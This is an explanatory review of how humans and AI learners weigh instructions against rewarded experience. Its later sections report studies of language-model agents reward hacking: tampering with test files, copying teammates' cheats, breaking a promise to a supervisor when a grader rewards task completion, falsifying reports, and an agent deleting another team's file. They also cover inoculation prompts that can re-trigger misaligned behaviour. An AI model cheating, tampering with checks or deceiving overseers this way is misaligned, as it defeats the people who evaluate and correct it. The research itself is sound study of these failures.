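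Suppose a learner favours a false hypothesis and 70% of the evidence contradicts it. If the learner misreads 20% of that contradicting evidence as support, 56% of all the evidence still seems to contradict the hypothesis, so the belief tends to weaken. If the learner misreads 30% of it, only 49% of all the evidence seems to contradict the hypothesis, so the belief tends to grow stronger with experience. The change occurs at a misreading rate of just under 29%. Rabin and Schrag prove that a learner with a strong enough bias may become almost certain of the false hypothesis even with unlimited evidence.

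### When is it reasonable to persist?

How long a learner should stick to advice depends first on how often the adviser is right. Suppose the learner knows that one option wins 70% of the time and the other 30%, and that the adviser names the better one 90% of the time. The odds that the advice is right start at 9 to 1. Each loss from the recommended option or win from the other divides these odds by 7/3, and each opposite result multiplies them by 7/3. The learner should change its mind once it has seen three more results against the advice than for it. This margin rises to six if the adviser is right 99% of the time, and to nine at 99.9%. When the advice is wrong, 70% of results go against it, so the learner takes about 23 trials on average to reach a margin of nine.

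Participants in Tardiff and colleagues' study saw the pair with the falsely praised symbol 80 times, and by the end a typical participant had only just stopped preferring that symbol. At these win rates, they would have seen about 32 more results against the statement than for it. They would have learned more slowly because they didn't know the win rates, but trust alone explains their persistence only if they thought it was almost impossible for the statement to be false.

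Forgetting makes the explanation more plausible, as it did in Doll and colleagues' Bayesian model. Someone who remembers only the last ten results has, on average, seven against the advice and three for it, which divides the odds in favour of the advice by about 30. If those odds started at 99 to 1, they fall to about 3 to 1 and stay around there however long the task lasts.

People can combine evidence fairly well over short periods. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) had 46 people look for the one button out of four that usually lit up red. After two to 15 presses, they picked the right button about 61% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the best possible strategy and 25% for guessing. But these games were much shorter than the symbol task, and the players got no advice about which button to choose.

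A learner who doesn't know how reliable an adviser is can work it out from the advice and the results. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, built a computer agent that does this while it acts. It considers several types of adviser, from one who suggests actions at random to one who nearly always suggests the best action, and updates its belief about which type it is dealing with. In one simulated task, agents collected rock samples and earned these average scores:

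| Agent | Poor adviser | Good adviser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores advice | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| Follows every suggestion | 12.4 | 27.6 |
| Learns how reliable the adviser is | 23.6 | 27.8 |

Following a poor adviser blindly was much worse than ignoring the advice, but the agent that learned whom to trust still benefited somewhat from the poor adviser. An adviser's reliability can also change, because advisers get tired or face new conditions. When the agent allowed for a 5% chance at each step that its adviser had changed, its score with the poor adviser fell only slightly, to 23.3.

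A learner that follows Bayes' rule can still choose badly if it is wrong about the adviser. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) simulated an expert who chose the best action half the time and a random action otherwise. In problems where the expert had something to teach, an agent that assumed the expert was always right kept making mistakes that reduced its reward.

People also adjust to how reliable an adviser is, at least when they receive advice repeatedly. *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* estimated how much weight players gave to advice compared with another cue. One player with a consistently helpful adviser gave the advice a weight of 0.54, while one with a consistently misleading adviser gave it 0.12. In *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems*, players bet more points when they saw their adviser as stable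 and when either the advice or their own experience was clearly the more precise guide. Someone who hears a single false statement before a task has no earlier advice from which to judge the adviser's reliability.

A learner also needs to try options other than the recommended one. Always choosing the option with the highest estimated value can lead a learner to keep choosing an inferior option, and wrong advice makes this more likely. If the recommended option wins 60% of the time and an untried one wins 80%, a learner who starts with 8 imagined wins and 2 imagined losses for the recommended option will probably never try the better one.

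Thompson sampling, described by Russo and colleagues, avoids this problem. For each option, the learner draws a random value from those that are plausible given its evidence, then chooses the option with the highest draw. With the counts in the example, the learner would follow the advice 80% of the time on its first choice and otherwise try the unfamiliar option. It would keep testing the advice as long as the other option might be better.

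Testing advice is a bad idea if a mistake could be fatal, as with a warning about a poisonous mushroom. A learner can also gain very little information from testing advice about rare events. Suppose an adviser who is right nine times out of ten warns that a shortcut causes an accident on one trip in 100. Fifty safe trips only lower the odds that the warning is right from 9 to 1 to about 5 to 1, because 50 safe trips would happen 61% of the time even if the warning were true. The odds become even only after about 220 safe trips. A driver who ignores the warning after a month of safe trips gives too much weight to experience.

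Sticking with advice can help a learner even when the belief behind it is wrong. Biele and colleagues simulated learners who made 100 choices among four options after receiving a recommendation. Some had only a high starting value for the recommended option, and others had only the outcome bonus. Even when half the recommendations were bad, the learners with the bonus usually earned more. They earned less only when the options were hard to tell apart and the bonus was large enough to make a bad option look better than a good one.

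After good advice, the bonus kept learners on a good option. After bad advice, learners with a high starting value stayed with the bad option until they had unlearned that value. A moderate bonus interfered less with learning. The bonus's advantage probably depends on learners choosing partly at random, since someone who always picks the option with the highest value doesn't need a bonus to stay with a good one. The simulations didn't include a learner who counts results as in the example above, so they don't show that a bonus beats Bayes' rule.

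### How to tell trust from bias

Strong trust and bias can look the same in a short experiment. A much longer one would help distinguish them, because a trusting learner who remembers the results eventually reaches the right estimate, while a biased learner may settle on a wrong one. Tardiff and colleagues' participants were still improving in the last block, so nobody knows whether they would have reached the right estimate.

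The order of the results is more informative. Pilditch and Custers found that a favourable claim had a lasting effect on people's choices only when the first results supported it, although the two options were equally rewarding overall. Trust alone can't easily explain this, because a Bayesian learner should not give special weight to early results. A learner who thinks the odds are fixed should consider only the total numbers of wins and losses, and one who expects the odds to change should give more weight to recent results. The finding fits Rabin and Schrag's model, in which early support makes the learner more likely to misread later results.

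Single results can help too, because trust slows learning from wins and losses alike, whereas a learning bias does not.

Researchers could also tell people that a coin toss had picked the recommended option. A Bayesian learner would then ignore the recommendation, so any remaining preference for that option would suggest bias. Pereg and colleagues came close to this by replacing their cartoon teacher with a lottery wheel, which people still followed to some extent. But the procedure was otherwise the same, so the wheel's picks may have been right more often than not, and following them could have been sensible.

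Rabin and Schrag's best evidence for misreading comes from people whose views move further apart after they see the same evidence. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment read studies of whether it deters crime. Afterwards, each group held its original view more strongly. If everyone had read the studies the same way, both groups should have moved in the same direction. Still, it can be reasonable to doubt a study that contradicts much of what one already knows, so this experiment doesn't fully separate trust from bias either.

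### The instructed bandit task

*Learning from language and experience* (Ho and Gureckis, 2023) turns the Bayesian answer into a model that can use many kinds of hints, such as "one of the options pays more than 25" or "two options are similar". For each hint, the model gives every possible set of payoffs a score and multiplies the learner's belief in that set by the score. A yes-or-no hint gives a score of 1 where it is true and 0 where it is false. With a vaguer hint, such as "option 1 pays around 40", the score falls gradually as the payoff gets further from 40.

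Su, Ho and Gureckis (2025), in *Integration of Language and Experience via the Instructed Bandit Task*, added a setting for how much weight the learner gives to the hint, and tested the task on 63 people, of whom 61 completed all 15 games. In each game, players made 20 choices among five options worth different numbers of points. In one set of games, the options gave 10, 20, 40, 60 and 70 points on average. Players saw a helpful hint, a misleading hint or no hint, and any hint stayed on the screen throughout the game.

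People chose the best option most often with helpful hints and least often with misleading ones. Those who were told which option was best usually chose it first, but then checked the advice by trying the others for five to seven choices before settling on it. People given a misleading hint started out worse than those given no hint, then improved.

Su and colleagues contrast this recovery with the lasting bias that Doll and colleagues found, but the misleading hint in Su and colleagues' study was much easier to overcome. In the example, the hint was that the option worth 20 points was better than the one worth 60. Someone who believed it could still discover that another option was worth 70. The rewards also varied by only about three points around their averages, so trying each of the two options once would nearly always show that the hint was false. In the symbol task, the false statement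 recommends an option directly, and no single result can refute it.

A related weakness is that the model gives no weight to possibilities in which a yes-or-no hint is false, so the learner can never discover from experience that the hint was wrong. Simulated learners can still improve by finding a good option that the hint doesn't mention. Giving the hint some chance of being false would solve the problem, and the size of that chance would measure how much the learner trusts the adviser.

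The model reproduced the broad effects of the hints, but not the order in which people tried the options. Its choice patterns correlated with people's at only 0.2 to 0.3, compared with about 0.9 for a language model trained on human choices.

### Advice in video games

*Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) applied Bayes' rule to a much harder problem, in which players must discover a game's rules as well as its payoffs. The study used ten simple video games made of coloured squares. Nobody told the players what the colours meant, so they had to find out, for example, that touching yellow was deadly or that they could win by removing every green square. Each game had four levels, and players had up to 15 lives.

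The analysis covered 120 people, each of whom played five of the games. A third had only their own experience. Another third also read a message from a person who had already played the game, and the rest read one from a computer model that had played it. Colas and colleagues then gave the same messages to new copies of the model to compare how people and the model used them.

The model considers many possible sets of rules and applies the same formula as before:

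belief in the rules ∝ prior belief × probability of what happened in play × probability of the message

The prior belief favours simple games. The model tests how well a set of rules explains what happened in play by running those rules as a game, replaying its own moves 20 times and counting how often the same events occur. It tests how well the rules explain the message by giving them to a language model, prompting it for advice to a future player, and calculating how likely it would be to write exactly the message received. For example, a warning to avoid yellow is more probable if yellow kills the player than if it is harmless.

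A game with only five kinds of object has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of rules, so the model keeps 20 candidate sets at a time. It drops the less likely ones and tries changing one rule at a time. The language model also generates rules that fit the message. The model chooses actions based on both their possible gain and how much the 20 candidates disagree about the outcome, so it tends to test what is uncertain.

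Messages from people cut the median number of attempts needed from 4 to 2.25 for human players and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the model. They helped most when the rules were hard to guess or there were several dangers, and least when a game mainly required quick reactions. In four games, players whose messages warned them about dangers died 37% to 67% less often. In a game about combining objects, players who had read about the key combinations discovered them 43% to 83% faster. Players received randomly assigned messages, but a writer who mentioned a danger may also have given better advice in other ways, so the warnings may not explain all of the improvement.

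About 11% of the messages from people contained mistakes. In one game, a message wrongly warned that green blocks were dangerous. The person and the model who received it never touched green blocks in their first three attempts, while other players touched them about five times on average. This is only one human player, but it shows how a false warning can prevent the harmless touch that could cast doubt on it. The model had no way to judge whether an adviser was reliable, and Colas and colleagues say that future models will need one.

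Messages from the model helped people at least as much as messages from other people did. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines speed and success, model messages improved people's scores by 0.15 over playing without advice and human messages improved them by 0.12, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model learned clearly more from model-written messages than from human ones. This was true even when it wrote the advice after watching human players, so the difference came from the style of the messages rather than from better knowledge of the game. People wrote about strategies and feelings and used comparisons such as "orange is like terminator", which the model had difficulty using.

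Colas and colleagues also tested chains of ten simulated players, each of whom had two lives and then wrote a message for the next. Later players usually did better than the first. But in a game with two good strategies, a message could describe only one, and following it sometimes led later players away from the other and made their results worse.

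## What happens when a language model is told one thing and rewarded for another?

Training tends to move a language model towards whatever earns reward, even if that conflicts with its instructions. But the instructions it receives during training also affect what it learns. A language model is an AI system that developers train first to predict text and then, often by reinforcement learning, to carry out requests.

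Language models can learn in two ways. A model can use the instructions, examples and results in its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. This does not change the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, so it starts afresh with the next prompt. In training, an algorithm adjusts those parameters to make rewarded answers more likely. A model's readiness to follow instructions comes largely from earlier training, much as Skinner thought people's readiness comes from earlier rewards.

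### Learning within a prompt

The simplest tests of learning within a prompt are bandit tasks, which are repeated choices like the one between the two slot machines. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave these tasks to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models often settled on one option too early and never went back to the best one. Only GPT-4 explored well, and only when the prompt included a request for step-by-step reasoning and a summary of the results so far. These models are long out of date, and the tasks included no misleading advice.

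Reward hacking means earning reward in a way that its designers did not intend. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied it in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps. The agents were based on six leading models and could pass an automated check by doing the task or by cheating. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

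Marking the cheat as rejected gave little protection. When Vaid changed only the label on the example, most agents copied the cheat even though it was marked as rejected. The agents behaved more like Collins's habit process, which strengthens even wrong responses, than like a learner that keeps a running estimate of each response's value. But the example also showed them how to cheat, so they may have been using it as information.

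The effect, which arose without any training, carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again when no teammates' work was visible, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

### When the reward ignores the instruction

Developers often train models to reason by rewarding correct final answers to maths problems. This reward does not depend on whether the answer follows the user's other instructions.

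*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, on 420 maths problems. The problems came with added instructions that a computer program could check, such as a limit of 500 words, a ban on commas or a required closing phrase. The best model followed every instruction on only 51% of the problems.

Fu and colleagues also trained four small models by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers:

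| Model | Followed every instruction, before | After | Maths score, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 10.0% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16.0% | 10.5% | 13.6% | 28.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | 9.3% | 8.3% | 18.9% | 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 9.8% | 7.9% | 20.7% | 32.6% |

All four models got better at maths and worse at following instructions. But the first model's drop in instruction-following was two problems out of 420, and only the second model's drop, from 67 problems to 44, is hard to attribute to chance. None of the models followed instructions well to begin with. Training them to imitate long worked solutions also lowered their instruction-following scores, so reinforcement learning isn't the only cause.

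Part of the problem may be that long reasoning puts a lot of text between the instruction and the answer. Fu and colleagues tested this by repeating the instruction at the end of the reasoning. One larger model, Qwen3-32B, then followed every instruction on 59% of problems instead of 44%, so it had evidently been able to follow more of them than it did. However, its share of correct answers fell from 70% to 64%.

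Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, gives a mathematical explanation of why this kind of training doesn't protect instruction-following. A policy is a learner's rule for choosing what to do, which here means how likely the model is to give each possible answer. Suppose there are four kinds of answer:

| Answer | Reward for correctness only | With a bonus of 0.1 for compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, follows the instruction | 1 | 1.1 |
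| Correct, ignores the instruction | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, follows the instruction | 0 | 0.1 |
| Wrong, ignores the instruction | 0 | 0 |

If only correctness is rewarded, a model that always solves the problem earns the full reward whether it follows the instruction always, half the time or never, so training doesn't favor the policy the user wants. With the bonus, the policy that always complies earns more than the others. Xu proves that even an arbitrarily small change in reward can break such a tie between policies.

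That result assumes a learner that always takes the best option. If training also encourages some randomness, as it often does, Xu shows that the best policy follows the softmax rule, and a small bonus has a smaller effect. Given two correct answers, a 0.1 bonus for the compliant one would lead the model to choose it 62% of the time at a temperature of 0.2 and 88% at 0.05.

A tie in reward explains why instruction-following can decline, but not why it declines rather than improves. Xu suggests that the model does whatever is easiest. Following an instruction can also make a problem harder to solve, in which case the rewards are not tied. Qwen3-14B solved 71% of Fu and colleagues' problems without the added instructions and 64% with them. If ignoring the instructions restored the higher rate, the model would earn 0.07 more reward per problem on average by ignoring them, and only a compliance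 bonus above 0.07 would make following them worthwhile.

In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model directly for following instructions. They mixed maths and science questions with requests that contained up to five instructions. A correct answer to a question earned a reward of 1, and the reward for a request was the average score across its instructions. A program checked instructions such as a required format. They trained a second model to estimate whether an answer followed instructions that require judgement, such as imitating an author's style. To get training examples for this second model, they added instructions to a request one at a time. They counted an answer written after an instruction was added as following it, and an answer written just before as not following it.

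This training raised one 7-billion-parameter model's score on a standard instruction-following test from 61.7 to 71.7. Its score on another test, which used kinds of instruction not included in the training, rose from 55.2 to 60.7. The model's average over six tests of reasoning and knowledge stayed at 52.0, though its scores on two sets of competition maths problems fell by one to three points. So most of the loss that Fu and colleagues found is probably avoidable, at least for instructions that developers can check.

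### When the reward and the instruction conflict

A model that does what its developers intend will behave identically to one that does whatever earns reward, as long as the reward matches the developers' intentions. It is just as hard to tell whether a person follows an instruction because they trust it or because they want to please the experimenter.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two kinds of model apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at four stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader (the automated process that scores answers in training)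 rewarded one thing, while users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. In another copy's documents, the two were swapped. The more the copies' behaviour differed in the direction the grader supposedly rewarded, the more the model was following the grader.

If the researchers had stated the preferences in the prompt, the model might have disbelieved them or realised it was being tested. They described two parties with opposite preferences because earlier trials with only one party had given ambiguous results. A model that reads only that the grader likes something may infer that users like it too, and do it for their sake.

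Most of the tests used coding style choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader, though of the four main sets, two showed the increase strongly and two gave mixed results. The stage of training made much less difference when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. This suggests that the increase was not just a general improvement in absorbing documents, which should have affected those cases too.

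Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Documents say the reverse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
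| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the documents roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise, but multiplied the late version's odds by almost 70. The late version was more honest than the early one when the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty. So more training had made the model's honesty depend much more on what the grader supposedly rewarded, rather than simply making the model dishonest. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result.

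To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of the four sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The original model already leaned that way, and the training to please users may not have fully worked. The method therefore gives better evidence of how a model changes than of whom it ultimately follows. These versions of o3 also had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released model would behave.

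An instruction can also stop a model from learning to cheat even when cheating is rewarded. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models on number puzzles that earned full reward for either solving the puzzle or tampering with the files that defined and checked it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. But when the researchers first trained it to imitate about 15,600 worked examples, of which 1.2% happened to contain cheating, reinforcement learning raised its cheating rate to over 96%.

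When the prompts forbade tampering during reinforcement learning, cheating stayed below 20%. This is probably because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that occurs. If an instruction stops the model from cheating, the model rarely gets rewarded for it, much like the button-pressers who never tried pressing faster. But the model's success rate on the puzzles settled near 40% with a mildly worded ban and fell to zero with a stricter one.

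### How often do current models cheat?

The security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, it has 25 scenarios, and agents attempt each variant five times. In one, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using. Gray Swan's figures, together with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), show very large differences between models:

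| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

A capable model need not cheat often. We can't tell from the rates why the models differ, though, because the companies train them differently and Gray Swan tests only the finished products. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but a model may still recognise that it is being tested, as some did in Højmark and colleagues' study, and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

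Harder tasks may lead to more cheating. Earlier in 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which had 475 runs. According to AISI, when researchers asked the models about their cheating, they called it wrong less than half the time. They often described it as allowed, and the institute thinks some may have misunderstood the rules. Some cheating may therefore come from misreading the instructions and not from preferring the reward.

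Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. Without a warning, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest prompt listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Warnings seemed to increase cheating in four models, though this may be chance, since the study's 1,518 runs amount to only one attempt per model at each task under each prompt.

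### When the instruction permits what the reward favours

If developers can't fix a faulty reward, they can change the instruction to match it, a technique called inoculation prompting. During training, the prompt explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour. Afterwards, developers remove the request and use the model with ordinary prompts. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, October 2025) tested this technique.

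Asking a model for bad behaviour during training makes sense as a way to prevent it if training changes the model most when an example is unexpected. If a model can answer either honestly or by cheating, and training shows it an example of cheating, the algorithm raises the score of the cheating answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that answer. With an ordinary prompt, p might be 0.05, so 1 − p is 0.95. If the prompt asks for cheating and the model would probably comply, p might be 0.9, so 1 − p is only 0.1 and the score rises much less.

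This works like learning from prediction errors. The instruction already predicts what follows, as the first cue did for Kamin's rats, so the model has less to learn about cheating when nobody asks it to.

Wichers and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of unwanted behaviour: writing programs that pass only the visible test, relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreeing with users' wrong answers, and writing abusive replies. They trained small models to imitate examples that contained both the unwanted behaviour and a useful skill. With a suitable prompt, the models picked up less of the unwanted behaviour and kept most of the skill. In the programming test, the model trained with either of two of the four prompts wrote more correct programs than it had before training, even though every training example passed only the visible test.

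Prompts that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally protected the model better, as the prediction-error explanation implies. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in the four cases where the researchers could measure them. But the explanation is incomplete, because in the main programming test the prompts protected the model even though none of them made it cheat before training. That model had not yet learned to follow instructions, so it may have learned to connect the request with the cheating during training.

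Wording can also make a large difference for no obvious reason. In the test of agreement with users, telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

These experiments all trained models to imitate fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, so a prompt that invites cheating also changes what the model practises. Khalifa and colleagues tried inoculation prompting in this setting, using their number puzzles and the model that had learned to cheat. The method brought cheating below 20% once they removed the invitation. However, the model's success at solving puzzles dropped early in training and only partly recovered, perhaps because it had spent so much of its training cheating.

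Two other methods worked better. Removing the cheating examples before any training kept cheating near zero, and the model ended up solving about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of all. The other method kept the examples but cut the reward for cheating from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. The model kept getting better at solving puzzles under these penalties, and larger penalties reduced cheating more.

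The size of the penalty, p, matters because it determines how often the model must succeed honestly to do better than by cheating. An honest attempt earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, while cheating that is certain to work earns 1 − p. Honesty therefore earns more on average only if its chance of success is above 1 − p, which is 75% with a penalty of 0.25 and 25% with a penalty of 0.75. This method requires detecting cheating during training. That was easy here, because cheating always involved changing a file, but it may be much harder in other tasks.

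*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. It also cites a 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, which found that inoculation prompting only partially protected against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

Another limitation is that a user can bring the behaviour back by typing the inoculation prompt. Africa and Holmes trained three models on examples that included reckless advice, such as advice about extreme sports. Such training can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They used an improved form of inoculation prompting that adds harmless examples. When they typed the original prompt into the finished models, between 12% and 32% of answers to unrelated questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned in the comparisons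 that could show an effect. Dubiński and colleagues, whom they cite, found that a prompt that merely resembles the original can also trigger the behaviour, even if it means the opposite.

To prevent this, Africa and Holmes replaced the English prompt with an invented word that the model learned to associate with the unwanted behaviour. They removed the word from the model's vocabulary before use, so no user could type it. In the same comparisons, typing the English prompt then produced misaligned answers at most 8% of the time. The method also worked against some reward hacking, but it failed to prevent abusive replies or agreement with users' wrong answers.

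Even where the invented word worked, the models had still learned the unwanted behaviour, and the training had mainly changed which prompts could bring it out. A computer search with full access to the parameters found prompts that brought back much of the behaviour in one of the three models and part of it in another.

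## What do the human findings suggest for building agents that follow instructions?

The human findings suggest that designers should consider where in an agent an instruction acts, because that determines what happens when the instruction is wrong or stops applying. Researchers disagree about where instructions act in people, so the human data can't show which place is best. But the equations they use to model human behavior also describe simple artificial agents, and we can work out how those agents would behave.

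### Four places to put an instruction

An instruction can change an agent's beliefs about the world, its reward, the weight it gives to outcomes, or its choice rule. Suppose again that someone falsely recommends an option that wins 30% of the time over one that wins 70% of the time.

A Bayesian learner treats the recommendation as a belief, represented as a set of imagined results, and adds real results as they come in. The real results eventually outweigh the advice, as long as the learner keeps trying both options. Colas and colleagues' model does much the same with the rules of a video game. In Biele and colleagues' outcome-bonus model, the recommendation changes the reward, so every result from the recommended option is valued above what the learner actually received. In Doll and colleagues' learning-bias model, the recommendation makes wins from that option count for more and losses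 count for less. In Tardiff and colleagues' fixed choice-bias model, it adds a bonus only when the learner chooses.

The table shows how often each learner picks the recommended option after long experience, and what happens when someone then switches the instruction off. The settings are again a bonus of 0.5, a learning-bias factor of 3 and a temperature of 0.2. The last column assumes a learning rate of 0.1 and ten more tries of the option with average luck.

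| Where the instruction acts | Human model | Instruction in force | Just after it goes | Ten tries later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs | Bayesian counting | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Reward | Outcome bonus | 62% | 62% | 24% |
| Weight of outcomes | Learning bias | 62% | 62% | 24% |
| Choice rule | Fixed choice bias | 62% | 12% | 12% |

Removing the instruction doesn't change the Bayesian learner's behavior, because it has already learned that the instruction was wrong. The outcome-bonus and learning-bias learners also behave as before, because the instruction inflated the values they learned, and only new results can lower them. The choice-bias learner had already learned the right value, so it acts on that value as soon as the instruction is removed.

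A smaller bonus would do less harm. In Biele and colleagues' experiment, people given bad advice chose the good decks less often in the first half than people given good advice, but the gap was smaller in the second half.

Someone can cancel an instruction by correcting it, which means saying that it was false, or by withdrawing it, which means saying that it no longer applies. The difference matters for the Bayesian learner but not for the last three learners, whose bonuses and factors don't represent whether anything is true. If a manager tells an agent to stop using a supplier because the contract has ended, the agent has no reason to think worse of the supplier. If the manager says that the original praise was a mistake, the agent should drop the praise but keep its own results.

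To do that, the agent needs to record advice separately from its own experience. The earlier learner, whose advice was worth 8 imagined wins and 2 imagined losses, then saw 6 real wins and 14 real losses, so its estimate is 0.47. With separate records, it can replace the advice with the neutral starting point of one win and one loss, and the estimate falls to 0.32 at once. If it has kept only the running estimate, it can't tell which part came from the advice.

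When people are told that a rule has changed, they seem to update only part of what they have learned. Atlas and colleagues told participants that two images, one of which predicted shocks, had swapped roles. Activity in the striatum switched, but activity in the amygdala continued to track past shocks. A designer who corrects an agent and sees one kind of behaviour change shouldn't assume that the rest has changed too.

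### What comes back when the instruction goes

If an instruction overrides an agent's learned values only when the agent chooses an action, the values themselves stay the same. This is useful if the instruction was false, but dangerous if the instruction was right and the rewards were faulty.

Suppose an agent has learned a value of 1 for passing a test by tampering with it and 0.4 for doing the work honestly. A ban on tampering adds a bonus of 1 to honest work when the agent chooses, so at a softmax temperature of 0.2 it works honestly 88% of the time. If the next instructions omit the ban, that falls to 5%. Months of good behaviour under the ban may make no difference, because an agent that rarely tampers has few chances to learn a lower value for tampering.

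The brain model of Huang and colleagues shows how a learner can follow new instructions perfectly and still keep an old habit. They first trained the model's slow pathway on ten rules linking situations to responses, then taught the fast pathway ten new rules that rearranged the same situations and responses. The model made no errors on the new rules because the instructed response outweighed the habitual one. But a unit representing the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain area that registers conflict between responses, still became active because the slow pathway kept activating the old response.

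Practice can retrain the slow pathway, so old behaviour returns only if following the instruction hasn't yet retrained it. This retraining would never happen in an agent that doesn't learn while it works.

An instruction in a language model's prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so we should expect its effect to end when it is removed. In Kouremetis's tests, models cheated far more without a warning than with the strictest one, which fits this expectation. The result doesn't show that the warning worked as a choice bias, because it may also have changed what the models interpreted the task as allowing. Either way, a developer who tests a model only with its usual safety instructions won't find out how it behaves without them.

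Building the instruction into the reward avoids a sudden relapse because the agent comes to value compliance, but this can be hard to undo. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) reviews how neutral things become rewarding. In one experiment, by Parkinson and colleagues, rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then gave the rats the sugar water with a chemical that made them ill. The rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue, so they seemed to want the cue for its own sake. An agent that comes to value compliance in this way might keep carrying out an instruction after the reason for it has gone.

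### Herd's case for instruction-following

Much of the debate about advanced AI is about what goal developers should train it to pursue. One candidate is human values, so that the system does what is good for people without being told to. Another is following instructions. Seth Herd, who moved to AI safety after 23 years of building neural network models of the brain, has argued since 2024 that instruction-following is easier to achieve and that developers are more likely to choose it. He is writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can reason and learn about any topic, including itself.

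Part of the argument for training an AI to follow instructions is that it is easier than getting it to share human values. Sharing human values requires a definition of ethics that the system can't misunderstand or reinterpret, whereas people giving instructions can decide what they want as they go. Herd (2025), in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, adds that developers already train models to follow instructions, so it is the default if AGI arrives soon, and that it lets them keep control of what they build. It should also make the AI easier to correct or stop, so the first attempt needn't be perfect. People could also order the AI to be honest about its own goals, to help fix them, and to check what an instruction means before doing anything major.

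Herd claims that instruction-following is better than the alternative developers might realistically try. Herd doesn't think it makes AGI safe, and would rather nobody built AGI yet.

The argument about likelihood seems stronger than the one about ease. In Fu and colleagues' 2025 tests, even the best reasoning model followed all the added instructions in only about half of cases, although Herd wrote that same year that models rarely fail to obey instructions. Teaching a model to follow instructions could still be easier than teaching it ethics, but developers had not yet made instruction-following reliable.

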